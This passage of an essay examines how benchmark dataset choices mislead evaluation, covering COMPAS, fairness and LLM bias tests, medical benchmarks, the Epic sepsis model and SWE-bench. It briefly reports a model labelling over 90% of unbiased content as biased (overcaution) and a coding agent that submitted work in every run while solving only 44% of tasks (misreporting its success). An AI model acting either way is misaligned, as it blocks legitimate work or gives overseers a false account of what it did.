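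The labels in COMPAS are less direct than those in Adult, where people reported their own incomes. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that the dataset records whether police arrested a person again, not whether the person committed another crime. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, two people who behave identically can get different labels. An algorithm could then have equal error rates across racial groups on the recorded labels but unequal ones on actual offences.

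Past arrests are among the model's main inputs, so the same policing affects those too. The sample is also selective, because rearrests before trial can be observed only among defendants whom courts release. If judges detain Black and white defendants at different rates, the released groups differ in ways that the data don't show. Not all of these faults are dataset selection bias. Using arrests to measure crime is a problem of construct validity, while the missing detainees are a problem of coverage.

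Equal error rates would not guarantee equal treatment either, because judges decide how to use a risk score. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that many judges ignore the recommendations and may depart from them more often when the defendant is Black.

The file that most researchers use also contains a processing mistake. ProPublica meant to follow defendants for two years. It correctly removed people it had followed for less time if they had not been arrested again, but it kept those who had been. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found 998 people who should have been removed and who inflated the number of repeat offenders by about 40%. Removing them lowers the reoffending rate in the file from 45.1% to 36.2%.

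The mistake in ProPublica's COMPAS data affects some measures more than others. It can't change the false positive rate, which counts only people who did not reoffend, and it barely changes the false negative rate. But it substantially changes the share of people labelled high-risk who went on to reoffend. These differences matter because ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS relied on different measures to reach opposite conclusions about racial bias.

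Even with the data fixed, a disparity on COMPAS can come from the particular model a researcher trains. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models had very different error rates for each group. Averaging the predictions of many models left a gap in false positive rates of only 1.8% to 3%, far smaller than many papers report. A researcher who trains a few models and keeps one may therefore attribute a disparity to the data or to an intervention when another training run would not have produced it.

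### Missing and merged groups

The choice of datasets also determines which groups' treatment researchers can study. Simson and colleagues examined 142 papers, which reported 280 experiments on 36 datasets. They compared the personal attributes in those datasets with the ones that human rights charters and anti-discrimination laws protect.

None of the datasets recorded religion, although seven of the eight charters and sets of laws in the comparison refer to it directly and the eighth refers to creed. Three datasets recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used that information to assess fairness. Many included some measure of wealth or social class, which researchers usually ignored or treated as an ordinary input. Part of the reason is that European data protection law restricts collecting data on religion and health. Researchers can therefore report steady progress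 on fairness without any evidence about religious minorities or disabled people.

Researchers then remove more people from the data. COMPAS has six racial categories. Of the 59 papers that explained how they handled these categories, 38 dropped some groups, 20 merged groups, and one left the data unchanged. In 53 of the papers, only two groups remained. Many interventions work most easily with two groups, and results for very small groups are unreliable.

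Merging demographic groups can hide a disparity, just as an overall score can. If a model wrongly labels 19 of 95 Hispanic defendants and 3 of 5 Asian defendants as high-risk, the merged group's error rate of 22% hides the 60% rate for Asian defendants. Five people are too few to support a conclusion, but dropping them from the analysis removes the reason to look for more data.

Simson and colleagues tested how several data processing choices change the ranking of models on Bank Marketing, a dataset of a Portuguese bank's sales calls. Nine papers had prepared the dataset in seven ways, differing in the version of the file they used, the attribute they treated as protected (age, job or marital status) and how they divided people by age. The researchers trained and ranked 13 models on each of the seven preparations. Rankings by predictive performance were similar across preparations (mean correlation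 0.747), but rankings by equalized odds were almost unrelated (mean correlation 0.04). The researchers did not test how dropping racial groups changes the rankings.

A low correlation is less surprising where the protected attribute changed, because a model can treat age groups equally but married and single people unequally. The gap between the best and worst models also averaged only 0.10 for fairness, against 0.20 for performance, so noise could more easily change their fairness ranking. Still, papers that all name Bank Marketing as their dataset could reach different conclusions about which model is fairest, and the inputs weren't fully specified for half of the 262 prediction experiments in the wider review.

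### Seven interventions on 44 datasets

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment to test whether some interventions work well everywhere. They gathered 44 datasets for FairGround, a collection of data and software, and paired each dataset with one or more protected attributes, which gave 136 scenarios. They then ran seven interventions and a plain logistic regression on every scenario, using five random splits of the data, for a total of 5,440 models.

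No method was best in every scenario. LFR, adversarial debiasing and grid search reduction tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably. In many cases an intervention changed the results by no more than 0.01, on measures that run from 0 to 1. LFR sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Despite its good average rank, it also did poorly in the study of national income data, where it closed about 1 point of a 17.7-point gap, though that study used a different underlying model.

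The researchers then tried to use a dataset's properties to predict how much each method would change the violation of equalized odds. How well the other columns predict the protected attribute was influential for all seven methods. For example, if job title and working hours reveal most people's sex, a model can treat men and women differently without being given their sex. Differences in base rates mattered a great deal for some methods and hardly at all for others. The effect of adversarial debiasing depended more on the types of column in the data, such as the proportion of yes-or-no columns.

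These are associations across the 136 scenarios, so they don't prove that changing a property would change how well a method works. But someone choosing an intervention can check their own data for these properties, which a ranking on Adult doesn't let them do. FairGround also has coverage gaps, since nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States and the researchers reduced each protected attribute to two groups to suit all seven methods, a simplification the earlier study had criticised. The FairGround researchers also used their results to assemble smaller collections of datasets on which the methods behave differently.

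### Bias tests for language models

Researchers who study social bias in language models also tend to reuse a few datasets. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses BBQ and lists earlier studies that relied on it, sometimes together with StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs. Developers also use BBQ in safety evaluations. A typical BBQ question describes a young man and an elderly man talking in a park, then asks which one has trouble remembering things. The text doesn't give the answer, so a model that picks the elderly man is relying on a stereotype. Other BBQ questions include enough information to answer them.

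Common methods of testing for bias can rank the same models differently. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models in three ways: by accuracy on BBQ, by having another language model judge their answers to loaded questions, and by checking whether the tone of their answers changed with the group mentioned. For nationality bias, the smaller of two Llama models came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on tone. For gender bias, Flan-T5-XL came first with the judge and last on tone.

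Some of this disagreement comes from scoring. The Llama model lost points on BBQ for answering "Not answerable" when the text did identify a rude guest, which may reflect excessive caution rather than prejudice. The model used as the judge was also one of the five being ranked. With so few models, none of them frontier models, the study shows that rankings can differ but not how often they do.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, separated the content of test questions from their format. They rewrote items from several benchmarks in two forms. In one, the model answers yes or no about a single person or statement, such as whether a school should hire Mary. In the other, it must choose between two, such as Mary and James. They measured bias as the difference between the model's preferences for the two sides, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete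 preference for one side).

On RedditBias, a benchmark of stereotyped statements, the gender gap for the ten main models ranged from 0.51 to 0.82 in forced comparisons. A gap of 0.82 means the model chose the same side about 91% of the time. When the models considered each statement separately, the gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.16. Forced comparisons and separate judgments gave similar results when the text contained enough information to determine the answer.

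A forced choice can exaggerate a weak preference. A model that rates Mary very slightly more suitable than James, and picks her every time, would have a gap of 1. But an employer who asks a model to pick between two similar candidates is forcing the same choice, so the larger figure may be more relevant there. For an employer who has the model assess each applicant alone, the smaller figure is a closer match.

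The direction of the bias also depended on the benchmark. The models followed gender stereotypes on BBQ, favoured women when handing out advantages such as jobs, and overwhelmingly attributed toxic statements to men. The models' rankings changed as well. In forced comparisons, Qwen2.5-32B had the smallest gender gap of the ten on BBQ, at 0.06, but the fifth largest on RedditBias, at 0.74. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks works out at about −0.2. Ten models are too few to distinguish this from zero or from a moderate positive correlation, but the result doesn't support using one benchmark in place of the other.

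Good results on a bias test may not carry over to a closely related task. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama2-7B-Chat was highly accurate at identifying bias on BBQ, yet labelled more than 90% of unbiased content as biased. A company that used it to moderate messages because of its BBQ result would flag almost everything. Llama 2 is an old model, and newer ones may not make this mistake.

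There is less evidence about how these tests relate to ordinary use. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) argues that fixed answer options can't capture the complexity of real conversations, a plausible claim but not a measurement. *GenderBench* (2025) tested models from March 2025 on several kinds of task and found the most gender bias in creative writing, where the models also created female characters unusually often. The pattern of bias was very similar across models. For a publisher, the type of task might therefore matter more than the choice of model, and a multiple-choice test would miss the main problem.

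None of these studies compares test scores with how the same models treat people in deployment. That comparison would require records of real conversations and a way to tell which groups they concerned, and developers have good privacy reasons not to release this information. Without such a comparison, a low bias score on BBQ is evidence of how a model answers questions like BBQ's, and a claim that a chatbot treats its users fairly needs other evidence.

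### Datasets as test beds

Researchers who use Adult or COMPAS often reply that they aren't studying incomes or crime. They say they need a common dataset for comparing algorithms, even if its labels are old or its task is artificial. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts Bao and colleagues' criticisms but still reports results on COMPAS "only as a technical comparison" with an earlier method that had used the same data. Ding and colleagues distinguish between using census data to study algorithms and using it to study inequality, and they offer folktables for the first purpose.

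This defence works for some claims. If a paper claims that an intervention always preserves accuracy, one dataset where it doesn't is enough to refute the claim, even if the task is artificial. A shared dataset also lets researchers check whether they have reproduced an earlier result. And if a method reduces a disparity on Adult, that shows it can do so in at least one case.

Results from a single dataset are limited evidence of how effective a fairness algorithm is or how much accuracy it loses. When Ding and colleagues moved the income threshold but kept the same people, columns and algorithms, the amount of accuracy lost by enforcing fairness changed substantially. A researcher interested only in the algorithms would have reached a different conclusion about them at $25,000 than at $50,000. The dataset's creators chose the $50,000 threshold arbitrarily, so there is no reason to treat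 the result at that threshold as the algorithms' usual performance.

In FairGround, the order of the fairness methods varied across scenarios, which is evidence against assuming that the better method will stay better even if the size of its advantage changes. The threshold experiment doesn't refute that assumption, because it mainly shows changes in how well each method works, not in their order. Researchers have made the same assumption about ImageNet, but the designs whose ranking held up there differed widely in general ability, while many fairness interventions barely changed the results at all.

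Theory might still support a general conclusion about methods. One theorem implies that if a model is already as accurate as the data allow, adjusting its cut-off for each group, a form of post-processing, is the best way to satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds. Ding and colleagues think that well-tuned models are close to that accurate on the folktables data, and they conjecture that no other intervention will beat post-processing there. FairGround doesn't settle the question, because it adjusted the cut-offs of a plain logistic regression, which may be much less accurate than many of its datasets allow.

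## From a benchmark result to a claim about a system in use

A benchmark score usually passes between several people before it affects anyone outside research. A company compares scores to choose a model, then quotes them in sales material or in a system card, the developer's description of a model's tests and risks. A buyer or regulator reads the scores there. The buyer's staff set the threshold at which the system should act, and later use the published score as a baseline to check that the system still works. At any step, someone can leave out a qualification the next person needs, such as which cases the test included or what counted as a right answer.

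If a deployed system performs worse than its benchmark score suggested, dataset selection is only one possible cause. Differences in users, workflow, scoring rule or system configuration can also cause the gap, and many studies change several of these at once.

### Choosing a model by its score

When people turn a benchmark result into a claim about a system in use, the first qualification they drop is usually which cases the scores came from. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 1,536 items that physicians had constructed from Chinese-language material. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on the first level of items, knowledge of clinical guidelines; between 0.292 and 0.658 on the second, standardised patient scenarios; and between 0.182 and 0.447 on the third, real-world laboratory scenarios.

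A hospital that compared the models on guideline knowledge would see ten nearly perfect scores, no more than 0.022 apart. But on the real-world scenarios, the best model scored more than twice as high as the worst. The ranking also changed from level to level, so the hospital could easily pick the wrong model.

Dataset selection does not explain the whole drop in scores, because the levels involve different tasks. On the real-world scenarios, models averaged 0.770 for identifying the relevant clinical information, but only 0.165 for matching it to evidence and 0.160 for making recommendations. A guideline question may not require those last two steps, so comparing the scores can't separate the effect of the cases from the effect of the task.

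### A sepsis model, from information sheet to alarm

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. It also offers a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The problem was narrow development data and involved no public benchmark, but the published figure went through the same steps as a benchmark score.

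Epic's information sheet for its sepsis prediction model reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would get 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, whose data had not been used to develop it, and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts set to trigger at a score of 6, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only about 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis.

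#### What explains the drop

The headline figure didn't show how Epic had defined sepsis. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

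The Michigan study changed both the hospital and the definition, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the drop. A comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters, gives better evidence about the effect of patients. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. One team measured all nine hospitals, so differing definitions are an unlikely explanation. With only nine hospitals, though, it is hard to tell which of these features mattered.

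The buyer also needs to know where a figure was obtained. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Yet Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan result. Some of those organisations may have tested it and found that it worked for them, which is possible given the wide range of AUCs.

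#### Setting the alarm

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had done so, and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own checks at three sites. This time the developer's figures were a fair guide to performance elsewhere, if anything slightly low.

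A hospital can't tell from a good AUC which score should trigger an alarm. For each system, the study found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, and how many of the patients above that score had sepsis.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
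| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. Michigan's threshold of 14 would catch more cases at Emory but also raise more false alarms.

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon. Suppose a share $p$ of patients have sepsis, and the alarm goes off for a share $t$ of them and a share $f$ of everyone else. The share of alerted patients who have sepsis is then

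$$\frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

At MetroHealth, the alarm flagged 60% of patients with sepsis ($t = 0.60$) and only 4% of those without it ($f = 0.04$), but so few patients had sepsis that most alerts were false. With Oregon's sepsis rate of 6.4%, about half of the same alarm's alerts would be correct. Neither the AUC nor a threshold from another hospital tells a hospital its own sepsis rate, $p$, so it has to measure that rate in its own patients.

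Epic attributed the first version's weak results to poor calibration, meaning that the model's scores didn't match patients' actual risk, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A hospital can often compensate for poor calibration by moving the threshold, which at Michigan would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms. But the AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, so moving the threshold would have left it at 0.63.

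#### The score as a baseline

A hospital that monitors the model needs a baseline AUC for comparison. Suppose it uses 0.83, the lower end of Epic's range. At MetroHealth, the AUC could fall from 0.92 to 0.84 without anyone noticing, although the model would rank twice as many pairs of patients in the wrong order. At Michigan, the AUC would be below the baseline from the first day, perhaps only because the patients there are harder to assess.

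The baseline also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, hospitals ignore the model's scores in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, and the study excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The AUC alone doesn't show that the model is of no use to them.

Once an alarm is in use, it can also change the records that staff use to check it. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If they order these because the alarm went off, the alarm helps create the cases it then appears to have predicted. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. But all four systems had already used the old version, so the comparison can't show what happens when a hospital introduces its first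 alarm.

### COVID-19 models that never reached patients

In the first months of the pandemic, researchers published hundreds of papers on models that diagnose COVID-19 from chest images or predict how ill a patient will become. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from January to early October 2020 and found only 61 that documented their methods well enough for a full review. Many reported excellent results, with accuracies from 88% to 99% for the most common network designs on X-rays. Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models had potential clinical use.

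Of the 61 papers, 32 used public datasets, and 16 papers took their comparison group from the same public collection of pneumonia X-rays. The patients in that collection were all children between one and five years old, whereas the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model that only distinguished adults from children would therefore score 100% on such a test, but on an adult ward it would diagnose every patient with COVID-19.

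Hospitals most need the model to recognise adults without COVID-19, but a test like this includes none of them, which is an extreme form of dataset selection bias. The same choice also made the training data unsuitable, so adding these adults to the test would have revealed the problem but not fixed it.

Other faults had different causes. Researchers had built some public collections from older ones and released them under new names, which Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one such dataset combined several collections without realising that one already contained another. One team reported testing its model on outside data, unaware that this data included both of its training datasets. Such overlap between training and test data is contamination rather than dataset selection bias. Anyone could contribute images to many of the collections, so there was no assurance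 that the patients labelled as having COVID-19 had it.

The images also differed in ways unrelated to disease. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays. A program could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and almost 1. If each diagnosis comes mainly from one collection, a model can learn to recognise the collection instead of the illness.

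Testing on patients from elsewhere would have caught many of these problems, but 47 of the 61 papers tested only on data from the same source as the training data. Twelve used external data. Even external data would not have been enough if those patients were as unusual as the original ones. Some collections took their images from publications, where severe or striking cases are more likely to appear, but doctors would benefit most from a model that recognised the disease early.

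The review assessed how researchers had built and tested their models but did not test the models on new patients. It therefore doesn't show how much their accuracy would have fallen in a hospital, or how much of that drop the choice of datasets would have caused. A few of the models might have worked reasonably well, but a hospital could not have reliably identified them from the papers.

### Medical exams and patients

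Most studies of medical language models don't use real patient data. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048, or 23%, used real patient data. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

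*Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports that an earlier review of 519 studies found that 5% used real patient data. The difference between the two reviews may not mean that practice has improved, because they covered different periods and may have counted differently. Chen and colleagues also used a language model to help sort the studies.

OpenAI's models have scored above 95% on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, according to *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (2025). *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) notes that clinicians and hospital administrators immediately understand a phrase like "passing USMLE" (the US licensing exam). But a person who passes the exam has also spent years in medical training, so what administrators know about a doctor who passes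 doesn't carry over to a model.

*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) warns that companies may use model rankings as marketing, or to justify high-stakes deployment in settings that the benchmark doesn't reflect. Regulators have been more cautious than this warning might suggest. None of the 1,016 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by 2024 used a large language model, according to an analysis cited in the review of the knowledge-practice gap.

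#### Why the exam scores are higher

The same review compared 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge and 45% to 69% on tests meant to resemble clinical practice. The review concludes that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

However, the two ranges aren't directly comparable. HealthBench, one of the practice benchmarks, scores conversations against criteria that physicians wrote, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that four answers in ten were wrong. The review also cites a more controlled comparison, in which the model's diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on traditional written cases to 62.7% in dialogue with a patient.

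Memorised questions could explain some of the gap between benchmark scores and performance in use. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, and also asked them to reconstruct each hidden question from its answer options. The strongest models managed this for one question in four, which suggests that they had seen many of them before. Yet their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct. Memorisation therefore probably explains little of the high scores, and most of the gap must have other causes.

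In a study by Hager and others (2024), models did up to 15% worse on patient records than on medical licensing exams. The records come from MIMIC-CDM, a set of 2,400 cases in which the model must ask for examinations and test results instead of receiving everything at the start. Both the cases and the task differ from those in the exams, so the drop can't be attributed to either alone. MIMIC-CDM also covers only four conditions, all abdominal, so a good result on it would leave most of medicine untested.

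#### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to break down the drop in accuracy between testing a model alone and testing it with users. They reanalysed a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and others (2026) in which people used chatbots to identify a patient's condition and decide what to do about it. The models named the right condition 95% of the time when given a complete description written by doctors. People who used the same kind of chatbot named it 34% of the time, no better than people without one.

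| What the researchers measured | Accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to a doctor's description | 95% | |
| Model's answer to one message from a user | 83% | 12 points |
| Model's answer in a longer conversation with a user | 64% | 19 points |
| User's own conclusion | 34% | 30 points |

The first 12 points are the clearest example of dataset selection, because the task and scoring stay the same while the descriptions come from users instead of doctors. The next 19 points are harder to classify. They count as dataset selection if we treat long conversations as another kind of case, or as poor construct validity if we treat them as a different task. Either way, a better benchmark could include such conversations.

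The last 30 points of the gap arose between the conversation and the user's decision. No choice of test questions would have revealed this, because a benchmark that scores the model's answer doesn't record what the user does with it. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap, and that closing the rest requires studies of how people behave.

They warn that the individual figures depend on the order in which they changed the conditions, and that the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The proportions may not even hold for other outcomes in the same trial. Accuracy in choosing what to do next, such as looking after oneself or going to hospital, fell by only 12 percentage points, from 56% to 44%.

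#### Health workers and doctors

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with health workers, who might make better use of one than the public does. Workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from the model and could then revise the plan. Academic physicians who later reviewed the plans preferred the revised ones. But physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients without knowing which plans had been revised, saw little or no improvement.

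With the model's help, workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they didn't detect significantly more cases. Because the study used real patients in the relevant setting, unrepresentative cases can't explain why the two groups of physicians disagreed. The reviewers scored plans on paper, which proved a poor substitute for seeing the patient. Abaluck and colleagues would have reached a much more favourable conclusion if they had asked only the reviewers.

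Other studies are more encouraging. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to a chatbot did better on several patient-care tasks than those without. *AI vs. physicians* (DHInsights, 2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which a language model outperformed physicians at several kinds of clinical reasoning, although the researchers want prospective trials before anyone relies on this. So the knowledge that exams measure may well be useful in practice, particularly to a doctor who can tell good advice from bad. But the review of the knowledge-practice gap cites trials in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' reasoning, even though the model did better on its own.

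### Code that passes the tests

A coding agent's work is easier to check because the code can be run. On SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, an agent proposes a change to a project's code, called a patch, and passes if the project's tests succeed. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have regularly cited the results to show progress, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. A reader might assume that a model that scores 60% could resolve 60% of a project's problems.

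The AI evaluation organisation METR tested this assumption in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They decided whether to accept each patch into the project, as they would in their normal work.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On average, acceptance rates were about 35 points below the test scores before this correction and about 24 points below after it. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

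Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or failed to fix the problem. The gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions comes from the scoring rule and a difference in workflow, not from dataset selection, because both cover the same solutions to the same problems. A human developer normally revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it, but the agents had only one attempt. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems.

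Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject another valid solution. METR looked for this among patches that had failed the tests and found it for only one of 27 problems. The scoring errors on SWE-bench Verified therefore seem to have favoured the models overall. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better.

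METR's result doesn't show how dataset selection would change the score, because all of its problems came from the benchmark. The benchmark's narrow coverage of coding work is a separate reason for doubt. At a company that writes mobile apps in another language, the agent could pass fewer tests than on SWE-bench, and reviewers could still reject half of what passes. The company's problems could also turn out to be easier than the benchmark's.

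Changes in configuration complicate monitoring here, as they do in hospitals. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified with its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it "significantly upgraded" the scaffold in February 2026. A company that compared a January score with a March score could mistake a better scaffold for a better model.

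The choice of what to monitor also matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 agent runs on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every one of its runs, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them, so a dashboard that counted submissions would have shown no failures.

### Testing the system in use

A trial can avoid most of these inferences by measuring the system where people use it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, radiologists read the mammograms with the help of AI. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which was the practice the AI would replace.

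Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, as ecancer reported in January 2026. Because the trial observed radiologists using the software to screen women, its results did not depend on assumptions about whether archived images resembled those women or how radiologists would respond to the software's advice. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the two groups of women differed in some way that favoured the AI.

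The trial provides much weaker evidence about whether women's health improved. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Finding more cancers at screening is valuable mainly if it prevents later illness and death, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

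A trial in one country also cannot establish that the same system would work equally well in another. Women elsewhere may differ in age, breast density or how often they attend screening, and clinics may use different X-ray machines. In a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, there is no second reader for the AI to replace, so the saving in workload could be much smaller and the gain in detection larger or smaller. A clinic there would still have to extrapolate from the trial, but much less than from an exam score, because the trial tested the same task with radiologists and women at an ordinary screening.

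The result is also specific to the version of the software that the radiologists used. A developer that updates its mammography system every few years can reasonably rely on a long trial. Developers of language models replace them within months, so a two-year trial may end with good evidence about a model that is no longer in use. To rely on that evidence, a hospital would have to show that the new model behaves like the old one on the hospital's own patients.

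## Choosing and weighting datasets to match the intended use

Hospitals and companies can test a new model on cases that resemble their own without waiting for a trial, and survey statisticians worked out long ago how to choose such cases. The evaluator's steps are:

1. Define the use, including who will use the system, for what, and in which configuration.
2. List the kinds of case it will meet, and split any kind on which its performance is likely to vary a lot.
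3. Estimate each kind's share of use from logs, or from a survey of likely users if the product is new.
4. Draw test cases at random within each kind.
5. Multiply the score on each kind by its share of use, and add up the results.

The company choosing between models A and B could do this with its four settings. If it can afford 1,000 test items, it might match the shares of use by drawing 200 exam questions, 300 long documents, 300 items in other languages and 200 on recent events. On average, the weighted scores will then equal the models' true scores in use, 70.4 for A and 75.8 for B. If $p_i$ is a setting's share of use, $s_i$ the fraction of its cases that the model gets right and $n_i$ the number of items, the standard error is

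$$\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{n_i}}$$

The margin of error is about 2.7 points for A and 2.6 for B. B leads by 5.4 points, and the margin of error on that lead is about 3.8 points if the models answer separate items, and usually less if they answer the same ones.

Weighting can also correct for the wrong mix of test items. If the company already had 800 exam questions, 100 long documents and 50 items in each of the other settings, A's plain average would be about 87%. Weighting by share of use would give 70.4%, but the margin of error would be 5.6 points, twice as large as before. This is because half of the weight would fall on only 100 items, and the 800 exam questions don't reduce the uncertainty from those items.

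The shares of use are estimates too, but rough ones are often good enough. If staff sort 500 logged messages by hand and find that 30% are in other languages, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Moving 4 points from the share for exam questions to the share for other languages would lower A's score by only 1.3 points.

More seriously, logs record how people used the old system. Customers whose language it handled badly may have switched languages or stopped writing altogether. A survey can reach those people, though they may not accurately predict what they would ask a better system.

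An evaluator can weight every setting correctly and still test unrepresentative cases within one. Suppose half of the messages in other languages are in French, on which A scores 75, and half are in Wolof, on which it scores 45. If the evaluator tests only French, A's score for the setting will be 75 instead of 60, and its overall score will be 4.5 points too high.

It therefore helps to know where a dataset came from before using it to represent a kind of case. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a NIST face recognition dataset that contains photographs from the US archive of Mexican visas. Researchers have used it to evaluate face recognition in general. Knowing its source gives reason to doubt that the results carry over to other faces and cameras. But dataset makers often leave out such details. Longjohn and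 colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 papers introducing computer vision datasets, in which 36.6% of the papers gave no information about the people who labelled the images.

### Reweighting published results

If a benchmark's makers publish separate scores for each task, anyone can reweight them without running a model. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) did this in *fev-bench*, their benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. Energy supplies 26 of the tasks and nature only 5, so a plain average mostly reflects energy and a few other large domains. They gave each of the seven domains the same total weight, so one nature task counts as much as about five energy tasks. In a separate analysis, they grouped the tasks by time step, from minutes to years, and gave each group equal weight.

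The rankings barely changed. The four leading models kept their places under both schemes, and the top model's win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that it won, stayed between 90.8% and 91.4%. Lower in the rankings, a combination of classical statistical methods overtook a neural network called TFT when the time steps had equal weight. Its win rate rose from 45.5% to 52.7%, while TFT's fell from 51.4% to 45.5%.

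Weighting domains equally doesn't match any particular user either. A supermarket should put all of its weight on the 20 retail tasks, or on those most like its own sales. The result is still reassuring, at least about the top of this ranking, for someone who doesn't yet know what share of their work falls in each domain.

### Cases that nobody tested

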